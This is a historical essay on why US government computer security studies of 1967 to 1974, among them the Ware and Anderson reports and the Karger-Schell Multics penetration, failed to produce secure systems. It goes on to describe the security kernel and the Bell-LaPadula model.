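# Why early warnings about computer security failed to produce secure systems

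## How shared computers created the security problem

Computer security is the work of keeping people from reading, changing or disabling data and programs without permission. It became a field of its own in the 1960s, when institutions began to let many people use one computer at the same time. The United States military wanted to keep secret and ordinary information on the same machines, and between 1967 and 1974 the government commissioned several studies of the problem. These studies described the main weaknesses of shared computers and proposed a way to build better ones. Most systems sold since then have had the same weaknesses. Budgets, markets and habits explain why the studies changed so little.

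### From batch processing to time-sharing

In the 1950s computers did *batch processing*. Users sent their programs to the computer centre on coding forms, punched cards or paper tape and came back later for the printout. The machine ran the programs one after another. According to *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger 1997), a history of computer security in the US military, one program's output was normally still on tape or disk when the next started, and this caused little concern. Between jobs the operators could erase sensitive material or lock the tapes away. *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (Ware 1970), the report of a Pentagon task force, gave this as the reason the security problem had not seemed urgent before. Sites that handled secrets put the whole computer in a locked vault.

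*Time-sharing* means running several users' programs on one computer at once, with each user working from a terminal, often in another building. The computer switches between the programs so quickly that users rarely notice they are sharing it. By 1963, a system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) could serve up to 24 people over telephone lines. Time-sharing let programmers find and correct errors at the terminal instead of waiting several hours for the result of each attempt, and it left the expensive processor idle for less of the day.

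The software that makes this possible is the *operating system*, which early texts call the supervisor or monitor. It schedules the work, assigns each program its share of memory and equipment, and switches the processor between programs. It also has to keep the programs apart. Under time-sharing, different users' programs and data are in main memory at the same time. Main memory is a row of numbered cells, and a program can try to address any of them. The hardware and the operating system together must therefore check that each reference falls within the program's own area. The bounds of that area have to be adjustable, because fixed bounds would leave memory unused around small programs while large ones ran short.

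Early designers handled half of this task, stopping programs from writing outside their own areas of memory but often letting them read there. A stray write can wreck another user's work, and everyone notices, while a stray read does no visible damage. MacKenzie and Pottinger write that universities were not much concerned in practice with stopping users from reading each other's data, and that passwords were lax for decades. On one pioneering system in Edinburgh, passwords were still four letters long in the late 1980s, and nobody ever had to change them. Industry had similar priorities, although stray reads were the main danger to anyone with secrets on the machine. In 1967 Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects classified US communications and intercepts foreign ones, pointed out that several kinds of memory protection then on sale stopped stray writes but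 not stray reads.

The operating system is itself a program in the same memory, and whoever alters it controls everything it controls. How easily a user can try this depends on what the system lets that user do. Ware's task force ranked systems on this basis, from those where users could only run a few ready-made queries to those where they could write any program, including new programming languages, and so had close control of the machine. Time-sharing was attractive largely because it offered users that kind of freedom. Schafer recalls in *If A1 is the Answer What was the Question* that an early time-sharing system for the Q-32, a military computer, had no controls on access to data, and that a few users discovered by accident how to get round the operating system's safeguards. The Q-32 had a single protection state, meaning that its hardware gave the operating system no privileges that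 an ordinary program lacked.

### Why the military wanted one machine for several levels

Governments had long restricted access to secret papers. Each document has a *classification*, which in the United States runs from unclassified through confidential and secret to top secret. Each person has a *clearance*, the highest level they may read, so someone with a secret clearance may read secret, confidential and unclassified papers but not top secret ones. Special categories apply across the levels. Seeing information about nuclear weapons, for instance, requires a separate "Q" clearance. With paper, a locked safe and a clerk with a list are enough to enforce these rules. *Multilevel security* applies the same rules to a shared computer. People with different clearances use one machine that holds data of different classifications, and the operating system, instead of a clerk, must keep information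 from leaking from a higher level to a lower one.

*Computer Security Requirements* (Anderson, 1976), a cost study for the US Air Force, found two motives for sharing a machine between security levels instead of giving each level its own. The two motives make different demands on the technology.

One reason to share computers was the price of hardware. Grosch's law, a rule of thumb, held that the power *P* of a computer grows with the square of its price *C*, so that *P* = *KC*², where *K* is a constant. A machine that can do the work of *N* small ones therefore costs only √*N* times as much as one of them, so four workloads can share one larger machine for the price of two small ones. Anderson cited a survey of computers sold up to 1968 in which the exponent was higher, at 2.5 for scientific systems and 3.1 for commercial ones. Users who share a machine to save money don't need access to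 each other's data, so it would be enough to isolate them completely.

The other motive for sharing computers was to share data. Military commands increasingly depended on each other's records of supplies, personnel and readiness, but some of the people who needed those records had lower clearances than others. The system therefore had to decide, request by request, which information to release. Physical barriers could not do this, and a system that could was much harder to build.

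A defence contractor in St. Louis had a large, costly IBM mainframe that it used for classified work on a fighter aircraft. To recover some of the expense, the firm asked permission to sell time on the machine to local businesses, which would send in their jobs from remote terminals. The Department of Defense found that it had no policy on the question. According to *RAND and the Information Evolution* (Ware 2008), Willis Ware's memoir of the research institute where he spent his career, this request led the department to set up the task force he chaired. MacKenzie and Pottinger tell much the same story, but their source was also Ware. His preface to the task force's own report doesn't mention the firm. It mentions only a series of events in the spring and summer of 1967 and growing concern among contractors and military users, so the St. Louis request was probably one prompt among several.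 The contractor and the local businesses would have shared only the hardware, since neither had any use for the other's data.

The Military Airlift Command had the harder problem. It ran a cargo and passenger service for all the armed forces, and nearly everything about the service was unclassified. On rare occasions, such as a military emergency or a special operation, it had to classify a mission that used the same aircraft and crews. By 1970, according to Steven Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, the command had asked for a system that could process classified missions while people with no clearance kept using it. Lipner was close to these events as an engineer at MITRE, the non-profit corporation that advised the Air Force on computing. MITRE first looked for ways to meet the request without a new operating system, but its team soon saw that the problem was even harder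 than they had thought.

### What the armed forces did instead

In the meantime the services avoided the problem in three ways. They could buy a *dedicated* machine for each level or application, which lost the savings that had made large computers attractive and often meant keeping duplicate files. They could use *periods processing*, in which they ran secret work for some hours, paused while operators cleared the machine, and then ran unclassified work. Or they could run the computer at *system high*, which meant giving every user clearance for the most sensitive data on it.

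When classification levels took turns on one computer, clearing the machine between them took time, and nobody else could use it while one level had it. Security officers also could not be certain that the clearing worked. Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction* explains that they had to worry that top secret data might remain in memory or on the system's disk, and that some sites bought a separate computer for their most sensitive work to avoid that risk.

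System high was also expensive, because the service had to investigate people who might never need a secret document, and had to guard and encrypt every remote terminal as if it handled the highest level. It also left the software as weak as before. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, the report of an Air Force panel, observed that a uniform clearance eliminates the threat from inside "by definition", because no user can count as an intruder if everyone on the machine may see everything. A spy with a clearance, however, would have had access to everything on the system.

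None of the three options suited the Airlift Command. Its work depended on events, so it could not limit classified work to scheduled hours. A second computer would have split the records of one fleet between two machines. Clearing everyone would have meant investigating every user of a mostly ordinary transport service because of a few classified flights.

The 1972 panel estimated that this avoidance cost the Air Force about $100 million a year, and thought that secure shared systems might cut the cost of running computers with classified data by 20 to 40 per cent. James Anderson, the consultant who wrote the panel's report, acknowledged four years later that people had questioned the first figure, since he had calculated it as a percentage of the Air Force's whole computing budget and only part of it rested on hard data. His 1976 study counted machines instead, left out whatever he could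 not measure, such as guards and the administration of clearances, and estimated savings of at least $3 million a year. He considered this a conservative minimum, but it left officials who had to decide whether to pay for research into secure computers with two estimates more than thirty times apart.

### Tiger teams, trap doors and Trojan horses

People could learn how weak the operating systems of the day were only by trying to break into them. A group authorised to do this was called a *tiger team* and is now called a penetration test team. Around the time Ware's task force was at work, RAND sent one against a computer installation whose staff knew about the test. According to Ware's memoir, the team got in and then asked its sponsor, the Pentagon's research agency ARPA, whether to put a message on every terminal, crash the system, or tell the installation quietly. ARPA chose the last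 option. Other teams also got in, and by 1972 the Air Force panel knew of none that had failed.

Attackers can also prepare a system in advance with a *trap door*, a deliberately planted hidden way in. Trap doors often begin innocently. Ware's task force explained that programmers developing a system build an entry that bypasses the access controls so that they can make changes quickly, and mean to close it before the system goes into use. A dishonest programmer can add one and leave it open. The task force also used the term for accidental loopholes, which it called implicit trap doors, but the term now usually implies intent.

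A *Trojan horse* is a program that does its stated job while secretly breaking the security rules. It can work even if the operating system has no flaws. Suppose an officer with a top secret clearance runs a program that a colleague with a lower clearance wrote to sort files. The program runs on the officer's behalf, so the system lets it open any file the officer may open. While it sorts, it can also copy a top secret file to a place where the colleague can read it. The officer has done nothing wrong and sees only a sorted list.

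This could have happened in the ordinary course of work at the Air Force's data centre in the Pentagon. Lipner writes that programmers with secret clearances were to develop models there, which analysts would then apply to top secret data. Any of those programmers could have added a few extra lines to a model. Checking the user's identity would not protect the data, because the analyst running the model is entitled to see it. The system needs a rule that also applies to programs, whatever the user wants or believes.

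### Secrecy and integrity

All these examples concern disclosure because the defence officials asking about security thought of a secure computer first of all as one that kept secrets. Ware (1967), in *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems*, treated unauthorised access to information as a single problem, called "security" by the military and "privacy" by civilians, and thought the civilian version was less clearly defined in both law and practice.

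Banks, by contrast, were mainly concerned with *integrity*, the prevention of unauthorised changes to data, according to MacKenzie and Pottinger. A bank would prefer to keep its customers' balances private, but it loses money when somebody alters one. The armed forces also understood this danger. Anderson's 1976 study assumed that an enemy might corrupt Air Force data to put part of its forces out of action. But the armed forces gave integrity less attention than secrecy, and when they defined what a secure system should do, they began with the rules for classified documents.

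Commercial firms had no such rules. They did not rank their staff by security clearance or think they faced equally capable enemies. Twenty years later, Ware (1987) was still asking in *Computer Security Policy Issues* whether military and commercial aims could be reconciled. A computer that enforced multilevel security perfectly would have met the military's oldest need but done little to stop a clerk with a legitimate password from changing a figure in an account. Yet computer makers sold most of their machines to customers who employed such clerks.

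## What the government studies of 1967 to 1974 warned

### The 1967 conference session

Computer security became a public subject in April 1967, when Willis Ware chaired a session on it at the Spring Joint Computer Conference in Atlantic City. The Pentagon later asked him to lead its task force. Ware assumed without debate that spies would attack shared computers, and went through a typical installation part by part, looking for places where information could leak. An operator might load a doctored copy of the operating system. A maintenance engineer tracing a fault might learn how the software protections worked, then rewire the machine so that some instructions skipped the checks while seeming to behave normally. Outsiders might tap the telephone lines or pick up the radio signals that processors and terminals give off. A skilled user might work out the structure of the operating system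 and alter it to reach other people's data.

Bernard Peters of the NSA then advised designers to treat every user's program as hostile, to have the hardware block unauthorised reads as well as writes, and to keep the part of the operating system on which security depended small enough for people to check all of it. He put the extra cost of a proper monitor at about 10 per cent. Petersen and Turn (1967) were also hopeful about cost. In *System Implications of Information Privacy*, a RAND paper for the same conference, they thought that engineers could make the price of protection proportional to the amount a customer wanted. On these estimates, security looked like a feature that buyers could add as needed. Five years later, the Air Force's advisers estimated that redesigning a single operating system to make it secure would probably cost more than $10 million.

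Ware was less hopeful about security outside the armed forces. Military secrets came with laws, a chain of command and fixed levels of sensitivity, but a commercial network might serve many companies with no common authority or even an agreed code of ethics. He expected owners to buy only as much protection as a file's value to them justified, while outsiders would spend to get it according to its value to them. He added that owners would want protection only against the threat as they saw it, even if much more sophisticated attacks were possible.

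One of the systems presented at the conference was Multics, a time-sharing system that MIT was developing and the computer maker Honeywell later sold. Edward Glaser's *A brief description of privacy measures in the Multics operating system* (1967) described records of activity that one or two people would find extremely hard to destroy unobserved. Glaser also acknowledged that nobody yet fully understood systems of this size. Two Air Force officers later used Multics to test how well an intruder could hide evidence of a break-in.

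### The Ware report and its classification

The Pentagon's task force began work in October 1967 and delivered its report in February 1970. Its members came from the intelligence agencies, universities and defence contractors, and IBM was the only large computer manufacturer represented. They divided the dangers into accidental disclosure, deliberate penetration and physical attack, but treated physical attack as outside their scope.

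Ware and his colleagues described how deliberate attacks could work. If a system protected its files with four-digit codes, a user could try numbers until one opened somebody else's file. An attacker could splice an illegal terminal into a telephone line, intercept a user's sign-off signal, cancel it, and continue working under that user's name. An agent on the staff could disguise his activity as ordinary equipment trouble. The task force thought the most serious software risk was probably incomplete design, meaning unforeseen loopholes that an unusual action by a user could open. They wrote that operating systems were already too large to test under every set of conditions that might arise.

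The report's main conclusion depended on a distinction between closed and open environments. In a *closed environment*, every user has a clearance and works at a guarded terminal connected to the computer by protected lines. An *open environment* also has users without clearances, at unguarded terminals on ordinary lines. In a covering memorandum, Ware reported that existing technology could make a closed system acceptably secure but could not secure an open one, so anyone who put classified information on an open system had to accept a significant risk of disclosure. The Military Airlift Command needed an open system because it wanted uncleared staff to use the same machine that handled classified missions.

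The task force's belief that a closed system could resist even subversion by its own users did not last. The Air Force panel of 1972, which included several of the same people, thought the task force had listed conditions a secure system had to meet without showing that meeting them was enough. Anderson wrote that the earlier report had not had the impact the task force's members intended and might even have done harm by presenting the conditions this way.

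In the memorandum, the task force also asked the Pentagon to relax its rules prohibiting resource-sharing systems, so that contractors and military centres could buy such systems and learn from them. It wanted interim standards, research, and a technical body to certify that a given system was secure. It also wanted the government to influence the designers of future computers, because adding security controls afterwards would be too late. Ware wrote that the industry would "eventually have to supply" computers with proper safeguards, but he did not say what would make it do so.

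Few people in the industry could read the report. The Pentagon classified it as confidential, although its publishers acknowledged that it contained only information available in a well-stocked technical library. They feared that readers would take it for official policy because government agencies had helped to write it. The report therefore went mostly to defence agencies and their contractors.

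Ware gave two accounts of when the report was declassified. In his foreword to the RAND reissue, he wrote that the Pentagon's research agency declassified it on 10 October 1975 and that RAND reissued it in October 1979 to reach a wider audience. In a message of June 2000, he wrote that it had stayed classified for nine years, until RAND republished it in 1979. The foreword is the better evidence because Ware wrote it two decades earlier and named both the day and the agency. The later message seems to have merged the two events. On either account, civilian agencies and most companies had no general access to the report while manufacturers were designing the systems of the 1970s. The reissue also omitted the covering memorandum, which contained the list of conclusions and the request for research.

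### The Anderson panel and the price of patching

By 1972 the Air Force wanted a plan for building secure computers as well as a description of the problem. It commissioned a panel under James Anderson's firm, with Glaser as chairman and Major Roger Schell as the Air Force's project manager. Anderson and Glaser had both served on Ware's task force. The studies of these years came from a small circle of people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks and counts for less than the results of actual attacks.

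Anderson's panel concentrated on the *malicious user*, someone who has a legitimate account and can write programs. Walls, guards and encrypted lines do not stop such a user, who is already inside the system. Anderson explained that the systems of the day were weak against this threat because their designers had assumed that any violation would be an accident. The designers had dismissed deliberate attack as unrealistic for the commercial customers who bought most computers, so they built protection that could contain a faulty program but not a hostile one.

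The obvious response was to find the holes and close them, a method now known as *penetrate and patch*. The panel reported that after a successful attack on one large system, its user and manufacturer made more than 250 changes to the operating system, which took 10 to 15 person-years of work over six months. A second team then broke into the repaired system with less than one person-week of effort.

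The panel used this and other exercises to estimate what each approach would cost the Air Force and what it would then cost an enemy to break in.

| Approach | Cost to the Air Force per system | Cost to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the system as it is | nothing | $3,000 |
| Repair the known flaws | $500,000 | $8,000 |
| Rewrite selected parts | $1.5 million to $2.5 million | $100,000 to $250,000 |
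| Redesign and rewrite everything | $10 million | attack blocked |

Half a million dollars spent on repairs thus raised the attacker's costs by about $5,000. The figures are rough. The third row was an estimate for a method that the panel was not sure would work, and "blocked" in the last row described a system that nobody had built. But the panel had seen for itself that repairs achieved little, because they fixed only the known flaws. It estimated that a skilled attacker could find an unknown one in three months or less.

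Anderson called patching futile specifically "for achieving multilevel security". He was writing about systems that might hold national secrets and on which a foreign agent might have an account. But a business whose data were worth less than $8,000 to any attacker could reasonably have decided that patching was enough.

The panel's best-known figure, $100 million a year, was an estimate of what the Air Force spent working around insecure computers, not what it lost to spies. Anderson started with the $342 million a year the Air Force spent on computer staff and equipment, and added $5 million for guarding the sites. He judged that duplicate machines, night shifts and extra clearances made the average system about 40 per cent more expensive. If the 40 per cent is a mark-up on what the same work would have cost on secure machines, the avoidable part of the $347 million is 347 − 347/1.4, or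 about $99 million.

The panel proposed a research and development programme costing about $29.6 million. The $8 million usually quoted in accounts of the report covered only the prototype of a secure system, over six years. The rest was $5.7 million for supporting equipment such as secure terminals, $4.9 million for interim measures on existing systems and $10.95 million for longer-term research. If insecurity cost $100 million a year, a successful programme would have paid for itself in under four months. At the conservative minimum of $3 million a year that Anderson calculated in 1976, it would have taken about ten years.

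### Unchecked addresses and the buffer overflow

The second volume of the 1972 report lists attacks that had worked. To check a user's request, one operating system copied the list of authorised users and their passwords into memory that the user's program could also read, and left it there after rejecting the request. On several systems, a user could guess passwords without limit by interrupting the computer while it printed the message that the last guess had failed, which kept the system from counting the failed attempt. Some flaws remained because fixing them cost too much. Erasing memory and files after each use would have stopped users from searching them for other people's data, but Anderson noted that most customers were unwilling to pay for the computer time.

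One entry in this catalogue has become famous as an early description of the *buffer overflow*, the error behind many later attacks on computers. A buffer overflow occurs when a program reserves space for, say, 80 characters, receives 200, and copies them all without checking the length. The extra 120 overwrite whatever is next in memory. If that includes the address of the instruction the processor will carry out next, the sender can replace the address and take control of the program.

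Anderson described an attack similar to a buffer overflow. One operating system of the time offered a service that copied small amounts of data between its own memory and the user's. The code did not properly check the source and destination addresses, so a user could name a destination inside the operating system, overwrite part of it with his own instructions, and seize control of the machine. Many overflow attacks have the same result and the same general cause, a write to memory that the software fails to check.

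The mistake in Anderson's 1972 example is different from a buffer overflow. In his example, the user chooses the address, and the program writes data there without checking that the destination belongs to the user. In a buffer overflow, the program starts writing in the right place but doesn't check that the data fit, so they run past the end. Anderson's passage does not mention input that is too long.

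Anderson also described an attack, identified by Schell, that resembles the later part of a typical overflow attack. When some operating systems ran out of room to save the processor's working values, including the address at which to resume, they put them in the user's own memory. The attacker started an input operation that repeatedly wrote a record of his own into that area, then made a request that caused the system to save its values there. When the system restored them, it picked up the attacker's address and continued in his code with full privileges. This attack depended on timing and shared memory. Neither it nor the previous attack depended on overlong data, but both exploited faults closely related to the overflow, the fault that later programmers would make most often. By 1972 the Air Force had a written warning that unchecked writes to memory could give an ordinary user control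 of a computer, and that a saved address was a good target.

### The attack on Multics

Multics was the hardest test of the panel's claims because its designers had made security a main goal from the beginning. The Air Force wanted to use it at its Pentagon data centre, with secret and top secret users on one machine. It offered Honeywell a project to improve the system's security, but Honeywell at first declined because it considered Multics secure enough already. The Air Force then set out to show that it was not. Paul Karger, then a second lieutenant, and Schell, then a major, published their evaluation in June 1974 and reprinted it in their 2002 commentary, *Thirty Years Later*.

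Paul Karger and Roger Schell had less than half of one person's time for their 1974 evaluation of Multics, so they aimed to find a single weakness in each of three areas: hardware, software, and procedures such as passwords and logs. They guessed where a weakness might be, confirmed it, developed the attack on a Multics machine at an Air Force centre in Rome, New York, and then used it against the machine at MIT. They tried to act as a real agent would, by reading or changing sensitive data without the staff noticing.

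Multics divides its data and programs into segments, and the processor is supposed to check the user's rights every time a program refers to a segment. Multics also has eight levels of privilege, called *rings*. The core of the operating system runs in ring 0. Ordinary programs run in ring 4 and can enter ring 0 only through controlled gates.

To look for hardware failures, Karger and Schell wrote a program that attempted a forbidden operation once a minute. It ran for 1,100 hours over a year and found no failed component. While experimenting with it, they discovered that one unusual arrangement of instructions made the processor skip the access check. Honeywell told them informally that a modification to the MIT machine had introduced the error, and that engineers had then made the same modification at every other site.

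The software flaws came from compromises and oversights in a sound design. When an ordinary program passes a request into ring 0, it supplies the address of the data, and a checking routine follows that address to make sure the user may access that data. The attackers supplied an address that advanced by one step each time it was followed. The checking routine followed it to permitted data, and the ring 0 program followed it a moment later to data that the user had no right to change. MIT had independently fixed this flaw by banning that type of address, but the ban did not solve the general problem of checking what users supply.

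Two other flaws came from changes meant to improve Multics. To make the system faster, its developers had moved a privileged routine out of ring 0 into the user's ring, where a user could trick it into jumping to an instruction of his choice while it still held its privileges. They had also unlocked a processor register because the lock inconvenienced the designers of programming languages, although code throughout ring 0 relied on the lock. The developers began an audit to find all such code but never finished it, and Karger and Schell guessed correctly that some remained.

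With these tools the attackers overwrote the protected record of their identity, which Multics compared with the list of people allowed to open a file. They could then act as any user, including the system administrator, while the list of people logged in still showed their real names. They copied the encrypted password file. They also changed files and then restored the recorded date of last modification, using a system maintenance routine that another bug had left open to everybody. Glaser had hoped in 1967 that two people could not easily destroy such evidence without being seen.

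The evaluation gave the effort for each task, counting the time to find the weakness, confirm it and turn it into a convenient tool.

| Task | Hours of work | Computer charges |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing the hardware access check | 73 | $280 |
| Deceiving the check on users' requests | 30 | $330 |
| Jumping through the privileged routine | 2.5 | $20 |
| Exploiting the unlocked register | 88.5 | $550 |
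| Forging a user's identity | 15 | $120 |
| Planting a trap door | 18 | $80 |
| Copying the password file | 30 | $180 |
| Total | 257 | $1,560 |

Karger and Schell made these estimates afterwards and considered them on the high side. The estimates exclude the hardware testing program and a colleague's work breaking the password encryption. The whole attack took 257 hours, or about six and a half working weeks. Finding the weaknesses took only 73 of those hours, 60 of them on the hardware flaw. There is no estimate for a finished tool using the confirmed jump through the privileged routine because Karger and Schell did not take it further.

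"Multics Security Evaluation: Vulnerability Analysis" (1974) suggests that a recent computer science graduate with nine months' experience of Multics could have carried out the same attacks. Paul Karger and Roger Schell, who did the evaluation, were better prepared than such a graduate because both had worked on the system's development at MIT. But they had left MIT months before anyone proposed the evaluation, they used no privileged accounts in the attacks on MIT, and any user there could read the system's source code.

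The staff noticed little of the attacks. When an early attempt crashed the MIT machine in June 1972 because the attackers were working from an outdated program listing, the maintenance staff blamed a disk error. The task force had predicted two years earlier that an agent might hide behind what looked like ordinary trouble.

Honeywell's next machine, the 6180, enforced the rings in hardware, which stopped the specific attacks used on the older one, but it had flaws of its own. The first time an Air Force analyst logged in, one of the hardware tests accidentally crashed the machine. Karger and Schell then found that the system kept two entries for its most privileged set of commands and protected only one. Finding and exploiting the flaw took less than five hours. In September 1973 they used it to put an unauthorised message on the operator's console at Honeywell's plant in Phoenix, and Honeywell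 did not identify the cause until the following March.

"Multics Security Evaluation: Vulnerability Analysis" (1974) judged Multics significantly better than its competitors, despite the vulnerabilities it described. It recommended Multics for a system where every user had at least a secret clearance and the Air Force was willing to assume that none would attack. For an open system, it concluded that Honeywell would have to rebuild Multics around a small core that people could prove correct.

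### The trap doors

Karger and Schell also wanted to know whether an enemy could plant a lasting trap door in a commercial product. They put their first one in a ring 0 routine at MIT. It did nothing unless a program supplied a particular 72-bit key, and then it let that program read or write any word in ring 0. They told Honeywell about it in the spring of 1973, and the company recompiled the routine to keep the trap door from reaching customers.

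Karger and Schell planted another trap door at MIT, in the software for the new 6180, and this time Honeywell unknowingly distributed it to every site that had the machine. They confirmed that it had reached the Air Force's data centre in the Pentagon. It was harmless, but changing a single instruction would have made it dangerous. Their report only hinted at it, and nobody found it until about a year after publication. During a security audit at General Motors, which also ran Multics, the altered routine returned an odd error code, and someone investigated.

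To guard against this kind of tampering, the Pentagon's contract required Honeywell to deliver the *source code*, the form of a program that people write and read. A *compiler* translates source code into the machine code that the processor runs, so a customer can remove trap doors hidden only in machine code by recompiling the system from clean source.

Karger and Schell pointed out that an attacker could defeat this by altering the compiler. Whenever the altered compiler translated a certain part of the operating system, it would add a trap door to the machine code. Whenever it translated the compiler, it would build both alterations into the new version. The attacker could then remove every trace from the source code of both programs, and a customer who read and recompiled all of it would still get the trap door. Karger and Schell did not build such a compiler, but estimated that it would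 cost perhaps five times as much as the attacks they had carried out.

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, later built the compiler trap door into an early version of Unix. He described it in his 1984 Turing Award paper, credited the idea to an "unknown Air Force document" and asked readers for a better reference. Karger and Schell sent him a copy of the Multics evaluation, and he corrected the citation when the paper was reprinted in 1989.

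The demonstration mattered because military software came through similar channels. According to the 1974 evaluation, people without clearances were developing the operating system for the armed forces' worldwide command network on a fairly open time-sharing machine at Honeywell's Phoenix plant. Anderson's panel had found no evidence that anyone had yet planted a trap door maliciously, but it observed that computer centres installed their manufacturers' updates without question, so an enemy who broke into the manufacturer's machines would not have to attack the centres.

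### Why a failed attack proves little

By 1974 the tiger teams had an unbroken record of success. Anderson argued, for logical as well as practical reasons, that a system should not be considered secure just because a good team had failed to break into it. A successful attack proves that at least one hole exists, but a failed one shows only that the team did not find a hole with the time and ideas it had. He wrote that such a result leaves the security of the system unknown.

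Even extensive testing can cover only a tiny part of what a general-purpose system may have to run, because users can give it an unlimited variety of programs, in any order and with any timing. Many of the flaws that Anderson catalogued appeared only when two functions that worked correctly on their own combined in a way nobody had planned, so testing each function separately would not have found them.

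Deliberate trap doors are even harder to find by testing. The 72-bit key at MIT had about 4.7 × 10²¹ possible values. A tester trying a million keys a second would need about 150 million years to try them all, and would first have to know that a key existed and which routine accepted it. The trap door that Honeywell distributed was discovered because its error code was wrong, a mistake that a careful enemy might have avoided.

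Patching a flaw also does not necessarily undo what an intruder has already done with it. In *Looking Back at the Bell-La Padula Model*, David Bell (2005), who had worked on the Air Force's models of secure systems at MITRE, recalled how an attacker of the time could exploit this. After taking over a system, he could install a back door and then report the original flaw, earning a reputation for good citizenship while keeping his access. Bell also remembered that tiger teams often tried attacks that had worked on one system against another, and that many worked immediately. Manufacturers were making the same mistakes independently, so fixing one product did little for the others.

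Secrecy made this worse. When teams broke into a system, its managers were reluctant to release the details, and Karger and Schell complained that few reports of successful attacks were public. They argued that secrecy did not stop sophisticated attackers but did delay a proper solution, because it kept the evidence from people who could work on one.

Attacking one's own system is still useful. Karger was working for an IBM group that did such testing when he wrote the 2002 commentary, and he and Schell agreed that it finds flaws worth repairing. They objected to treating a failed attack as proof that a system is secure. To establish security, the 1972 panel wanted a security mechanism small enough for people to analyse completely, and repairing flaws would not produce one. The Honeywell system that the panel examined had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, most of which ran with full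 privileges.

### How well the warnings held up

The studies were mostly right on the technical questions. Looking back in 2002, Karger and Schell saw few, if any, fundamentally new kinds of vulnerability in current products. They were judging their own predictions, but several of these are easy to check. They had expected attackers to tamper with software on its way to the customer, and in August 2002 someone put a Trojan horse into copies of OpenSSH, a widely used program for secure remote access. They had predicted tampering with the routine that starts a computer, and viruses that did this had since become common. They had also expected hostile programs to reach businesses after foreign agents had used them against the armed forces, and by 2002 such programs were attacking companies and universities as well as the military.

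The early estimates of cost and difficulty were less sound. Peters's figure of 10 per cent and the task force's confidence in closed systems both came before anyone had tried to build a system that could resist a determined user. The panel's table of costs was more accurate, but its last row put the price of complete protection at $10 million per system, and the panel had no example to support this.

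The studies were weakest on who would buy computers and why. Ware came closest to addressing this in 1967, when he wrote that civilian owners would pay only for protection against dangers they could see. In *Security and Privacy in the 80s* (Ware, 1980), he recalled that progress outside a few defence installations had been very slow until some fires, bombings and sprinkler systems that soaked computers began to worry businesses. A business could deal with these visible dangers by installing locks and better sprinklers, and then feel that it had attended to security.

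The Air Force panel wrote its plan for a customer that wanted to protect classified data and might write its requirements into contracts. It warned that if the Air Force did nothing, others would not develop the technology on their own. It did not consider what would happen if the Air Force developed the technology and other customers did not want it, even though it had noted that manufacturers considered deliberate attack an unrealistic threat for most of their buyers.

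The studies also did not anticipate the personal computer. The security problem they examined arose because several people shared one expensive machine, and cheap hardware seemed to remove it. Karger and Schell wrote in 2002 that developers had drawn this conclusion about minicomputers and single-user machines and had left out protections that Multics had in the early 1970s.

The studies did consider networks. The Air Force commands that advised Anderson's panel all listed them as a requirement, and the panel explained the danger. Computers on a network accepted messages from each other on the assumption that the sender was secure, so an attacker who controlled one of them might compromise them all. The panel said it did not know how large the problem was and proposed further study. But the networks it had in mind linked a limited number of military sites, such as weather stations and command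 posts, with professional staff at each end. By 2002 strangers could reach an ordinary desktop computer over the internet, and its owner, who had no security training, was usually responsible for protecting it.

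## The proposed remedy and why it was hard to build

### A small core that checks every access

The 1972 Air Force panel wanted to put everything that security depended on into one small part of the operating system, so that people could examine that part completely and stop worrying about the rest. Roger Schell supplied the central idea, the *reference monitor*, a mechanism between programs and data that checks each attempted access against a list of permitted ones. According to Lipner, the panel required the mechanism to check every access to information, protect itself, and be small and simple enough for people to analyse and test completely.

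Multics had met none of these requirements. One unusual arrangement of instructions skipped the access check, and attackers overwrote the protected record of their own identity. The code that mattered was also too long to read easily. *Final Report of the Multics Kernel Design Project* (Schroeder, Clark and colleagues, 1977) put it at about 54,000 lines, worked on by perhaps a hundred or more programmers.

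The *security kernel* is the part of the operating system that implements the reference monitor. It is itself a primitive operating system that runs directly on the hardware, and the rest of the operating system runs on top of it. *Computer Security* (Schell, 1979), an article for Air Force officers, described a typical kernel as ten to twenty small routines. Only these routines control the storage equipment, so every other program has to call them to reach any data.

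Suppose an analyst with a secret clearance runs a program that opens a confidential file of flight schedules. The program sends its request to the operating system, which cannot open the file itself and so calls the kernel. The kernel compares the program's level, which comes from the analyst's clearance, with the label on the file. Secret is higher than confidential, so the kernel sets the computer's memory controls to let the program read the area that holds the file. The hardware then checks each of the program's memory references against those settings. If the file had been top secret, the kernel would have denied the request and left the settings unchanged, and the program would have had no other way to reach the data.

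With this arrangement, the operating system above the kernel can contain mistakes or even a trap door without endangering secrets, because the kernel still limits that code to data the user is allowed to see. A kernel also needs fewer developers, which makes it easier to guard against a disloyal one. MacKenzie and Pottinger report that while Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) was building a kernel for its VAX computers in the 1980s, it kept the development machine in a locked cage, inside a laboratory that only the team could enter, and did not connect it to the internal network.

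The size of a kernel depends partly on the hardware. Stephen Walker explained in *The advent of trusted computer operating systems* (1980) that disks and other devices on DEC's PDP-11 minicomputers could access memory directly, so a kernel for those machines had to include all the software that handled the devices. Honeywell added a protection module to one of its minicomputers. The module checked the devices' access to memory like any other access, which let designers leave the device software out of the kernel.

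### The Bell-LaPadula rules

A kernel needs exact rules to enforce. Schell wanted a mathematical model of security so that an evaluator could check the kernel against it rather than try to imagine every attack. Two earlier attempts had not satisfied him. Ware's task force had written a formal rule about who may read what, but nobody applied it. The System Development Corporation (SDC), a RAND offshoot, had built an experimental time-sharing system, ADEPT-50, that classified each new file according to the most sensitive material the job creating it had used.

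The model that became standard came from David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, who developed it at MITRE between 1972 and 1976 with Air Force money. It describes a computer as a set of *subjects*, meaning users and the programs that run for them, and a set of *objects*, such as files. Every subject and object has a level. The *simple security property*, or "no read up", forbids a subject to read an object above its own level. The *star property*, or "no write down", applies when a subject reads one object and writes to another:

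level of the object written ≥ level of the object read

A separate table records the permissions that owners grant at their own discretion. A subject needs an entry in this table as well as a suitable level.

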